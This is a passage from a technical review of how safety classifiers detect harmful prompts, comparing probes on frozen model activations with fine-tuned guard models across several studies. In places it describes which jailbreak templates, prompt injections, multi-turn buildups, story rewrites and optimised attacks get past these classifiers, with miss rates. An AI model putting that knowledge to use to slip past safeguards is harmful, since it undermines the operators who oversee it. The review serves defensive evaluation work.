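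A two-point accuracy gap between methods trained on the same data means little if the study tuned one more carefully than the other. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0. Neither method leaves the representation frozen, but the experiment shows how much a comparison can depend on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning of a small encoder beat LoRA by 2.1 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on harmful prompts and on harmless ones). When the team chose both learning rates by the same search, LoRA came out 0.4 points ahead. Each figure is an average over 15 training runs, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

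### Requests about biological weapons

Cunningham and colleagues trained all their classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of which try to get information about building biological weapons. Claude 3.5 models wrote the prompts from a written policy, and the team disguised them with jailbreak templates, ciphers and other languages. The guarded model was the largest in a family of Claude 3 Sonnet models. For comparison, the team fine-tuned four smaller members of the family as guards, which need about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% of the guarded model's compute. They also fine-tuned the guarded model itself, which would take too much compute for most uses but shows what the same model can do when none of its weights are frozen.

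About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were dangerous biology questions in disguise, and some of the disguises did not appear in training. The other 2,500 came from people who had tried to break an earlier Anthropic system and got a harmful response. The harmless prompts included OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that only look harmful, so false alarms were more common than they would be in ordinary traffic.

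The team's measure, the log-scale area for false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, becomes an average catch rate once it is divided by the width of the range:

score = (1 / ln 100) ∫ TPR(f) df / f, for f from 0.001 to 0.1

Dividing by f weights the ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% equally. Suppose a classifier catches 40% of harmful prompts throughout the first range and 80% throughout the second. Its score is 60%, whereas an ordinary average from 0.1% to 10% would be 76%, because the second range is ten times as wide.

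The table gives the order in which the classifiers finished.

| Place | Classifier | Trained part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guarded model, fine-tuned | all layers |
| 2= | Guarded model, last layer retrained | one layer |
| 2= | Separate guard, 25% of the compute | all layers |
| 4 | Separate guard, 9% | all layers |
| 5= | Moving-average probe on the guarded model | a weighted sum |
| 5= | Suffix probe on the guarded model | a weighted sum |
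| 7 | Separate guard, 2% | all layers |
| 8 | Separate guard, 0.6% | all layers |
| 9 | Mean probe on the guarded model | a weighted sum |

Switching from mean pooling to the moving average at test time alone raises the probe's score from below that of the smallest guard to above that of the second smallest. Testing only mean pooling would have made frozen representations look much worse than even tiny fine-tuned guards.

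The suffix probe and the retrained layer both rely on frozen layers and an added question about harm. The retrained layer did as well as a guard with a quarter of the model's compute, but the suffix probe did worse than a guard with 9%. Most of the probe's deficit therefore seems to come from its simple head. The frozen layers had computed enough information for much better accuracy, but a weighted sum couldn't extract it.

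### Retraining more layers

Cunningham and colleagues then retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers and found no clear trend in accuracy. If freezing layers were limiting the classifier, accuracy should have risen steadily towards that of the fully fine-tuned model as more layers were retrained. All the partly trained versions scored slightly below the full version, and they differed from one another no more than runs given the data in a different order.

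Learning rates could have hidden a trend. In early experiments, the best rate depended strongly on how many layers the team trained, so they adopted a rule of using higher rates for fewer layers. They also updated the weights in small batches, which made the choice of rate matter less. The rule came from smaller datasets, and searching for the best rate separately for each number of layers might have produced larger differences between them. Still, a large benefit from unfreezing would probably have appeared in at least one of the four attempts.

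However, the partly trained models had a much higher loss on the last 100 batches of training data, which they had not yet learned from, than fully trained models with the same test score. Their loss was similar to that of much smaller guards, which did far worse on the test. Choosing a classifier by validation loss would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

Cunningham and colleagues think the partly trained models generalise better because they are built on a larger model. The validation data came from the same generator as the training data, so a small guard could lower its loss by learning the generator's patterns, such as phrasings or templates it often uses. Those patterns are less useful for detecting attacks written by people. A model with only one trainable layer has less opportunity to learn them, and its frozen layers come from a large model trained on a great deal of other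 text.

The choice of measure may also contribute. Cross-entropy depends on how confident a classifier is, while AUROC depends only on how it ranks the prompts. A classifier that gives every harmful prompt a 0.6 probability of being harmful and every harmless one 0.4 has a loss of 0.51, and one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.01, though both rank the prompts perfectly. If partly trained models are just less confident, unfamiliar prompts don't explain some of the gap in loss. Measuring AUROC on the validation data would separate the two explanations.

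### Whole exchanges

The second Anthropic study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares a stronger probe with stronger guards. The probe is a linear one on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. The larger of the two fine-tuned guards is built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet, and the other on an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. All three classify whole exchanges. The team tested them on the same 7,000 recorded attacks it used to compare probe designs, again setting each threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. None of the three was trained on exchanges from these attackers.

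The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller guard and almost as few as the one built on Haiku 4.5. That is better than in the earlier study, where the best linear probe ranked below a guard with 9% of the guarded model's compute. The newer probe reads every layer and was trained with a loss designed for text that is still being generated. But the models, attacks and task also changed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the improvement came from the probe's design.

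The training data differed slightly in its labels. The guards learned from yes-or-no labels, while the probe learned from the probabilities that another guard, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, had assigned to each exchange. Such probabilities can carry extra information about borderline cases, but in this experiment a probe trained on yes-or-no labels performed similarly.

About 1.4% of attacks get past the probe, so the ranking depends on roughly a hundred of the 7,000 exchanges. Many of these may be variations on the same trick, since a person who finds a weakness will usually try it again. Small differences between two classifiers are therefore uncertain. The test also counts an attack as stopped if the classifier flags it at any point during the chatbot's response, even near the end, when the user has already seen most of the answer.

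The probe flagged more harmless science requests than the guards did, though the paper doesn't report how many more. Setting all the thresholds on WildChat can hide this problem because few conversations in a general collection are about subjects like toxicology. Suppose 1% of conversations are scientific. A classifier that flags 5% of those and 0.05% of the rest has about the same overall rate as one that flags 0.1% of everything, but it flags scientific conversations fifty times as often. An operator whose users include scientists would need to test the probe on their questions before concluding that it matches Haiku.

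### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained on about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and records of chatbots using software tools. The target was high-stakes text, a broader category than harmful text that includes, for example, a worried patient's question. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the team discarded cases that GPT-4o found ambiguous, which probably makes the test easier than real traffic.

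One study compared attention and softmax probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two kinds of monitor. Fine-tuned monitors, with up to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data as the probes. Prompted monitors, with up to 70 billion parameters, were given only an instruction and had to choose between two verdicts. The attention probe averaged an AUROC of 0.916, higher than every 1-billion-parameter monitor, prompted or fine-tuned, and both the prompted and fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B did better, as did the two largest prompted models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

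The probe looks weaker at low false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. Even prompted Llama 3.1 8B, which had a lower AUROC than the probe, caught more at this rate. None of these figures is good enough for a system that blocks users on its own.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On Aya Redteaming, a multilingual set of provocative prompts, the probe clearly beat every monitor except prompted Llama 70B, the model the probe reads. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that what counts as high-stakes is especially vague in this dataset and that each language model interprets it differently. On the mental-health posts, the probe did worse than almost every monitor, and McKenzie and colleagues have no explanation for this.

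The fine-tuned Gemma 12B is a doubtful baseline. It did worse than the smaller Llama 8B on the two datasets held out throughout development, and the team suspects they didn't tune it enough. On the tool-use dataset, its AUROC was about 0.9 with a batch size of 8 and below 0.7 with a batch size of 256. So the claim that probes match medium-sized fine-tuned monitors depends partly on a monitor that might have improved with more tuning.

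In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the probes labelled examples from the dataset being tested. Just 32 examples improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples the probes overtook the prompted 70B model. The fine-tuned monitors didn't get the same examples, so it is unclear which approach gains more from them.

### The larger model behind the probe

In all three studies, the probe uses activations from a model much larger than most of the guards it is compared with. The guarded model in the first Anthropic study needs 4 to about 170 times as much compute as the separate guards. McKenzie and colleagues' probes use activations from a 70-billion-parameter model, while their fine-tuned monitors have 1 to 12 billion parameters. In the second Anthropic study, the probe uses activations from Sonnet, and the better guard is built on Haiku. A probe can therefore match a guard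 because its underlying model represents the text better, even if freezing that model reduces accuracy.

Size can help a lot on unfamiliar text. Alderete and colleagues compared 400-million-weight models trained on Aegis 2.0 with an 8-billion-weight model that they only prompted. On Aegis 2.0, the best small model had a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, and the large one reached at most 78.9%. On WildJailbreak, a set of synthetic prompts that includes disguised attacks, the best small model fell to 69.6% while the large one stayed at about 78%. The large model was not trained for this task, so neither its training data nor a frozen head can explain the difference.

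This confound may not matter to an operator who already runs a large chatbot, because the chatbot's hidden states are already available and the choice is between a probe on them and whatever separate guard the operator could run. It does matter to anyone choosing how to use one particular model, such as a company that has room for an 8-billion-parameter classifier and must decide whether to freeze it. That company needs a comparison that uses the same model on both sides.

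McKenzie and colleagues' results allow a comparison of the two methods on the same model, although they don't present them that way. Their probe on the frozen Llama 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.887. The same model fine-tuned on the same texts outscored the 70B model's probe, which reached 0.916, so fine-tuning beat the 8B probe by about 0.03 or more. The 8B probe still beat every 1B monitor, so the size of the frozen model explains some of the probes' success against small guards.

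Probe accuracy rises more slowly as the frozen model gets larger. The probe on Gemma 3 27B scored 0.913, almost as high as the one on Llama 70B. Prompting may gain more from size. In one set of the paper's figures, the prompted 8B model scored 0.877, slightly below its probe, while the prompted 70B model scored 0.929, slightly above its probe. Another table gives 0.916 and 0.970 for the same two prompted models, which would put both ahead of their probes. In both sets of figures, the 70B model scored higher when prompted than when probed.

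In *LoRA-Guard*, Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024) also held the model fixed. They trained LoRA adapters on small chat models to detect harmful content, and switched the adapters off when the model was chatting. In one test, they removed the adapters and trained only the output head, trying both a linear head and one with two hidden layers. The adapters gave better results. However, the head received only the last layer's output, so a probe on middle layers might have narrowed the gap.

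The third matched comparison is from the first Anthropic study. Its fine-tuned version of the guarded model was only slightly better than a single retrained layer but far better than a linear probe. The three results are consistent with each other if the size of the head matters more than freezing does. LionGuard 2's pilot can't settle whether it does, because the two approaches it compared used different models.

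Two other differences favour the probes in Anthropic's first study. The separate guards started from models that had only learned to predict text, whereas a deployed chatbot has also been trained to be helpful and harmless, which may make harmful requests easier to recognise from its hidden states. Cunningham and colleagues point out that small models improve if developers train them on more text or teach them to imitate a larger model, so the guards could have been more accurate without using more compute to run.

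### Can fine-tuning damage a good representation?

Freezing saves compute and, in the results so far, seems to lose some accuracy, but an older result suggests that it can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found that fine-tuned image classifiers did better than frozen ones on familiar images but worse on unfamiliar ones. They also proved that this happens in a simple linear model.

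A small example shows the mechanism. A classifier receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Its prediction is

v (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ are the pretrained representation and v is the head. Pretraining has done its job, so b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the right head is v = 2. But in every training example x₂ is zero. A developer who freezes the representation and trains the head gets v = 2, which is correct for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂.

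Now suppose the developer trains everything, starting from v = 0. The training examples contain no information about x₂, so b₂ stays at 1. Meanwhile v and b₁ grow together, and with very small steps b₁² − v² stays equal to 1. Training stops when v × b₁ = 2, with b₁ at about 1.60 and v at about 1.25. The classifier now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which fits the training data perfectly but is 37.5% too low on the input absent from training. The error arises because b₁ changed while the head was still being learned and b₂ did not, so the two parts of the representation no longer match.

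The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v starts the second stage at 2, so the predictions are already right and fine-tuning changes nothing. On real images the representation is never perfect, so the second stage can still improve it. Kumar and colleagues tested all three methods on familiar images and on ten sets of unfamiliar ones, such as satellite photos from another continent.

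| Training method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't solve the problem. Even when the stopping point was chosen using the unfamiliar images, fine-tuning reached 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for a head on the frozen model. But fine-tuning was more accurate on the two test sets that closely imitated the training images, and it could also be more accurate when the pretrained representation was poor. The theory applies only when the representation is good and the test data differ greatly from the training data.

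The matched comparisons don't show that fully fine-tuned guards do worse on unfamiliar text than heads on the same models, although the theory would predict this because chatbots have good representations and face large shifts. Anthropic's fully fine-tuned model came first on a test with new disguises and human attacks. Llama 8B, fine-tuned on synthetic texts from GPT-4o, beat the probe on the same model when both were tested on other datasets. SIREN's head also did slightly better on the hidden states of fine-tuned guards than on those of general models.

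One possible reason is that many guards don't start with an untrained head. Anthropic's guards answer "harmful" or "not" through the language model's existing output layer, so training should change the representation less while the head adjusts. Alderete and colleagues tested something close to this by fine-tuning the same small language model in two ways, with a new head and with a verdict in words. On WildJailbreak, the model scored 57.7% with words and 56.5% with a new head. The version with words also flagged fewer of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, 45.7% against 53.3%, but with LoRA the order on OR-Bench was reversed. Before training, this model's choice between the words "safe" and "unsafe" was no better than chance, so its existing output layer may have offered little advantage over a new head.

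This explanation fits Llama 8B less well, because McKenzie and colleagues did give it a new, untrained head. Perhaps language models have enough spare capacity to learn a safety task without disturbing much else, or perhaps the shift from GPT-4o's texts to real ones was too small to matter. Training the head before fine-tuning the rest would still be an easy precaution, since fitting a linear head takes little time compared with fine-tuning.

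## Unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks

Freezing a model keeps its representation from changing, but the head can still learn patterns that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that classified more than 98% of familiar prompts correctly, then tested them on prompts from other datasets. One probe, on Gemma 3 27B, caught none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. They conclude that probes learn surface patterns, such as phrasing and trigger words, rather than whether a request is harmful. Their experiments support this for the probes they built, but those probes were trained on very narrow data.

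### What the failing probes had learned

Each probe is a support vector machine that takes the last token's hidden state at the last layer as input. It places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones, with at most 500 prompts from each. For the familiar test, they held back a fifth of the same data. For the unfamiliar test, they trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested on harmless instructions and questions from Dolly and harmful prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of prompts classified correctly for three of the seven models.

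| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar test | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
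| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

A bigger model didn't help here. The probes on Llama 70B caught fewer unfamiliar harmful prompts than those on Llama 8B.

Wang and colleagues also ran the familiar test with naive Bayes, a classifier that only counts words and short runs of words, to find out how hard the test is. Naive Bayes scored between 84% and 100%, usually above 95%, so vocabulary alone is enough to do well. This doesn't prove that the probes rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

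In a more direct experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts to make them harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the originals still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. After GPT-4o paraphrased these versions, the probes flagged at most 17% of them. Since both versions are harmless, phrasing probably accounts for most of the difference. Some of the rewrites may have been strange, though, because GPT-4o's instructions were to use similar-sounding words, for example replacing "launder money" with "lauder clothes". A false alarm on a sentence like that is less worrying than one on a normal request.

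The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which suggests that they react to trigger words. The problem on unfamiliar prompts remained when the probes read the first or a middle layer, and when they used a model without chat training. Logistic regression and a small neural network made the same mistakes on the rewritten prompts.

### How far the conclusion reaches

If nearly all the harmful training examples are questions and nearly all the harmless ones are commands, a probe can't learn from the labels whether grammar or topic matters. Something like this seems to have happened here. ForbiddenQuestions is a list of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. Dolly contains many questions, and in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

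Wang and colleagues evaluated every probe at a fixed threshold, but a better threshold wouldn't have corrected every probe's errors. The Gemma 27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. It therefore scored a tenth of the Dolly prompts above every HarmBench prompt, so its AUROC on these two datasets can't be higher than 0.90.

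The test didn't include a guard model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning would have produced a better classifier. The closest substitute was asking three of the chatbots directly whether each prompt was safe. They answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The chatbots can therefore tell whether these prompts are safe, even though the probes trained on their hidden states could not.

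Probes trained on other data did much better on the same harmful prompts. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes trained on data from SafeSwitch, an earlier monitoring system. These probes also read only the last token and use a fixed threshold, and one of them is on Llama 3.1 8B. Across three models, they caught at least 99.2% of AdvBench and 96.2% of HarmBench. The collapse is therefore more likely due to the narrow training data than to the choice of token. Doda's probes still had trouble with trigger words, flagging 23% to 36% of XSTest.

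Even directions fitted on a single pair of datasets can rank prompts from other datasets well. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions on AdvBench and Alpaca, and these had an average AUROC of 0.961 for HarmBench against Alpaca and 0.979 for HarmBench against XSTest. With JailbreakBench as the harmful set, the averages were 0.962 and 0.975. Several differences could explain the better result. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist mostly of commands, so grammar was less useful as a shortcut. Llorente-Saguer also took the highest value over all tokens, chose the layer on validation data and measured ranking instead of accuracy.

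### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

The full stops that Llorente-Saguer deleted almost separate AdvBench from Alpaca by themselves. They are a dataset artefact, a feature that reveals where a text came from and so, in a badly designed test, whether it is harmful. A probe on the last token is especially exposed to this artefact because the full stop may be that token. Near-perfect scores on a familiar pair of datasets are therefore weak evidence that a classifier detects harm.

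Fomin (2026) measured the effect in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. The usual test holds back some examples from every dataset. Fomin's alternative, leave-one-dataset-out, trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset.

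For a linear probe on the last token of the user's message in Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. On three other models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Results varied widely between datasets. With each dataset left out in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, and it flagged 17.4% of ordinary Enron emails. Fomin's version of HarmBench includes requests with accompanying context, which may make it harder than the version Llorente-Saguer used. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%, so the probe had depended on each to recognise the other.

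A classifier trained to identify a text's dataset from the hidden states was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Eleven of the datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising one of them reveals the label. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts.

Information about which dataset an input came from is hard to remove without losing some information about harm. When Fomin deleted the 16 directions that best identified the datasets and retrained the probe, average accuracy fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of injected emails and fell by 34 on a set of injections aimed at agents. Deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed average accuracy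 by at most one point.

In Fomin's results, the best settings for a probe also depended on the dataset. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. Moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the reply raised its catch rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65%, but reduced it on the injected emails from 71% to 29%. A developer who tuned either setting on one dataset could easily have made the probe worse on another.

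Better training examples can help more than changing the head. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text length and position in the conversation alone, without a language model, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 in the standard test for injection probes. They added matched harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations with the injection removed and harmless text formatted like an injection. On applications that appeared in training, the false-alarm rate on conversations without an injection fell from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models. On the harmless look-alikes, it fell from 92–98% to 3–16%.

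Kale and Vishwanath report that the same data also improved a text-only filter. The shortcut therefore comes at least partly from the training data, so a fine-tuned guard can learn it too. Qwen3Guard's developers took a similar precaution by pairing requests to make a bomb with requests to make a cake.

### Cyber misuse in prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes under conditions closer to real use. They used hidden states from Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as people attacking them, and both kinds of question resemble ordinary programming questions.

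The team kept the training, validation and test data separate and deliberately made them differ. The ordinary harmless prompts for training came from one Google product, and those for validation and testing came from another. The team set each probe's threshold using only short attack requests and harmless prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probe on coding prompts. The training data contained no very long prompts and no jailbreaks.

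The table gives the percentage of false alarms on the harmless sets and of misses on the attacks. The selected probe is the design described earlier that combines attention with rolling means. Flash and Pro are versions of Gemini 2.5 that the team instructed in writing to classify each prompt.

| Test set | Similar texts in training | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
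| Harmless: ordinary short prompts | yes | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Harmless: very long coding prompts | no | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Harmless: short security questions | yes | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 | 6.71 |
| Harmless: long-running security conversations | yes | 8.20 | 11.48 | 19.67 | 13.11 |
| Attacks: short requests | yes | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 | 16.01 |
| Attacks: built up over several turns | yes | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 | 20.85 |
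| Attacks: inside very long prompts | no | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 | 13.42 |
| Attacks: known jailbreaks | no | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 | 10.64 |
| Attacks: rewritten as stories | no | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 | 33.87 |
| Weighted error | | 6.18 | 2.64 | 2.04 | 2.21 |

The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of the attacks in very long prompts, while the selected probe missed 3.03%. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations, and 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories.

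The weighted error combines the nine test sets into one number. The published totals match this formula:

error = (50A + 5B + 2C) / 57

Here A is the average false-positive rate on ordinary short and long prompts, B is the average miss rate on the five sets of attacks, and C is the average false-positive rate on harmless security questions and conversations. For Flash, A is 0.5%, B is 11.5% and C is 16.9%, which gives 2.04%. The team gave A the largest weight because attacks are very rare.

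The result depends on these weights. The selected probe missed fewer attacks than Pro on average (16.5% versus 19.0%), but its weighted error was higher because it flagged more ordinary prompts. An operator with more attackers among its users might therefore prefer the probe to Pro. Flash did better than the probe on both ordinary prompts and attacks, but it flagged more of the harmless security questions.

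In Kramár and colleagues' main table, a variant of the selected probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, which is lower than the small Flash-Lite model's 3.71% but higher than the errors of Flash and Pro. This doesn't support their statement that the variant outperforms all the language models. They also warn that the error bars are wide. All the error rates on the harmless security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that there were only 61 of these conversations and that the selected probe's 11.48% amounts to seven false alarms. The evidence is enough to say that good probes came close to the prompted models, but not to rank them firmly.

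The differences between probe designs are more reliable. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version that did best on validation data, and estimated the role of chance by resampling. The selected probe beat the mean linear probe in every resample. It also beat the exponential moving average probe, which had worked well in Anthropic's first study. The moving average probe missed only 1.73% of attacks in long prompts, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts and 75.41% of harmless security conversations. Its weighted error was 8.63%, higher than the mean linear probe's.

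None of the language models was a guard model. The team tried eight other instructions without a significant improvement, but didn't fine-tune the models for this task. Each model gave only a yes-or-no verdict, with no threshold to adjust. Fine-tuning might have made them better on familiar attacks, but this study can't show how it would have affected their performance on unfamiliar ones. The language models also had trouble with long prompts. Flash-Lite missed 55.41% of the attacks hidden in them.

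### Jailbreaks and rewording

Jailbreaks test whether a classifier responds to a request's purpose or only to its wording. Doda placed harmful requests from SORRY-Bench inside jailbreak templates. The probes, trained only on plain requests, caught about 95% of the original requests. They caught 86.9% of the templated versions on Mistral 7B, 72.2% on Llama 3.1 8B and 63.6% on OLMo 3 7B. Widening the probes' middle layer from 64 units to 1,024 raised the rate on Llama to 78.0% but lowered it on OLMo to 55.7%.

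When the probes missed a jailbreak, they had usually given a high score at the original request inside the template but a low one at the last token. This was true of all 279 missed jailbreaks in which Doda could locate the request. Taking the highest score over all tokens would catch every jailbreak, but it would also flag every harmless question in XSTest.

Doda therefore tried a method that follows the hidden states from token to token. It fits one statistical model to the sequences in harmful prompts and another to those in harmless prompts, then compares how well they explain a new sequence z of T tokens:

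score = (1/T) [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

A positive score means that the sequence looks more like those in harmful prompts. The method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest, although both models had learned only from plain requests. Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the failures, not as a finished detector, and its false-positive rate is still far too high for that use.

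Guard models can fail in the same way. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, But* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on WildJailbreak's test prompts. Llama Guard flagged 56% of them, Mistral 7B with a simple instruction flagged 84%, and a small network on Mistral's last-token representation flagged 87%. But the network had been trained on WildJailbreak's training set. The false-alarm test was also easy, because it used exam questions that hardly resemble attacks. A larger head that read every token caught 95% of the unsafe prompts but flagged 15% of the exam questions.

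Fomin's comparison is fairer to the guard, because the probe never trained on the dataset it was tested on. Fomin set the probe's threshold to give the same 3% false-positive rate on harmless datasets as Llama Guard 3, then compared the percentage of attacks each caught.

| Type of attack | Llama Guard 3 8B | Probe on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4 | 63.9 |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 55.6 |
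| Instructions hidden in documents and emails | 27.4 | 60.4 |
| Attempts to extract a password | 15.2 | 54.1 |

Each classifier did better on the attacks closer to its training. Llama Guard is built to recognise harmful content, and its harm policy doesn't cover injected instructions or stolen passwords. The probe was trained on other datasets of injections and jailbreaks, so only the particular dataset was new to it. Based on this table, Llama Guard is the better choice for an operator worried mainly about plain harmful requests, and the probe is better for one running an agent that reads email, but neither catches enough to be used alone.

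Leave-one-dataset-out testing is impractical for a guard model whose developers don't publish their training data, so the alternative is to test it on new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and WildGuard's from 87.1% to 41.5%.

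These accuracy figures depend on both the guard's catch rate on harmful prompts and the share of prompts that are harmless, which is more than a third in the public set but only 10 of 145 in the new one. Catch rates calculated from Young's totals separate the two effects. Qwen3Guard's catch rate fell from about 90% to about a third, and WildGuard's fell from about 84% to about 40%, so both guards missed far more of the new harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B caught only about 20% of harmful prompts in either set, so its drop in accuracy from 51.1% to 24.8% mostly reflects the smaller share of harmless prompts.

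Young suggests that the guards may have seen the public prompts in training. Another possible reason is disagreement about what is harmful. The new prompts are disguised as business or research requests, and one of Young's examples is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many harm policies would allow that question, so passing it is not clearly a mistake.

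Adding harmless text to a guard's input can also change its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) examines chatbots that retrieve documents to help them answer, where the guard also receives the documents. Adding even one harmless, irrelevant document flipped some verdicts in the five guards tested.

The evidence doesn't show that either design is generally more robust. In the Gemini study, the selected probe missed 2.4% of the known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for prompted Flash, but it missed about twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories as Flash did. Attackers who can optimise their prompts against a probe can evade it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe that blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 adapted ones.

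### Tests to run before choosing

An operator can test for most of these failures before buying or building either kind of classifier. The operator should first set the threshold using harmless texts from its own traffic, then keep it fixed for all the other tests. A second sample of harmless texts can check the threshold. About 3,000 texts with no false alarms would give 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

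- Give the test set to a trivial program that uses only word counts, text length and final punctuation. If it does nearly as well as the classifier, the test set is too easy.
- Retrain a head several times, each time leaving out one whole source of data, and test it on that source. A source with only harmful texts needs harmless ones to compare them with, and *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses one shared pool for this. For a guard model with unknown training data, write new prompts under the operator's own harm policy and have at least two people label them.
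- Write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they are harmful, and check that the verdict changes. Then reword the harmful ones and check that it doesn't.
- Collect harmless texts that contain alarming words, including real questions from specialists such as nurses, chemists or security engineers. Report their false-positive rate separately.
- Put the same harmful request alone, at the start, middle and end of a very long text, next to an irrelevant document, and across several turns of a conversation. Do the same with harmless requests.
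- Place harmful requests in known jailbreak templates and in each language the users write. Keep some templates out of the training data.
- Have people try to defeat the complete system, as Anthropic did with its own, and check whether the answers they obtain are actually harmful. Some rewording makes a request harmless, and a classifier that lets it through is then correct.

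## Adding a new category of harm

Suppose an operator's classifier covers violence, hate speech and self-harm, and users start asking the chatbot to write romance scams, which are messages that fake love to get money. If the classifier uses frozen representations, the operator can refit a head with examples of scams, or add the examples to a stored set that the classifier compares new texts against. An operator with a guard model can edit the written policy the model is given, or fine-tune the model again.

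The times in the table come from LionGuard 2's pilot and from *kNNGuard* (2026), in which the security company Mindgard describes a stored-example method. They don't include finding and labelling examples, which usually takes longer than the computing.

| Procedure | What the operator supplies | Reported time | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit a head | labelled scams and other texts | 60 seconds for about 31,000 sentences | the head's |
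| Add to a reference bank | a few dozen labelled examples | 8 seconds for a bank of 100 | none |
| Edit the written policy | a definition of the new category | the time it takes to write | none |
| Fine-tune the guard again | labelled examples and a powerful graphics chip | 7 to 16 hours | the guard's |

### Refitting a head

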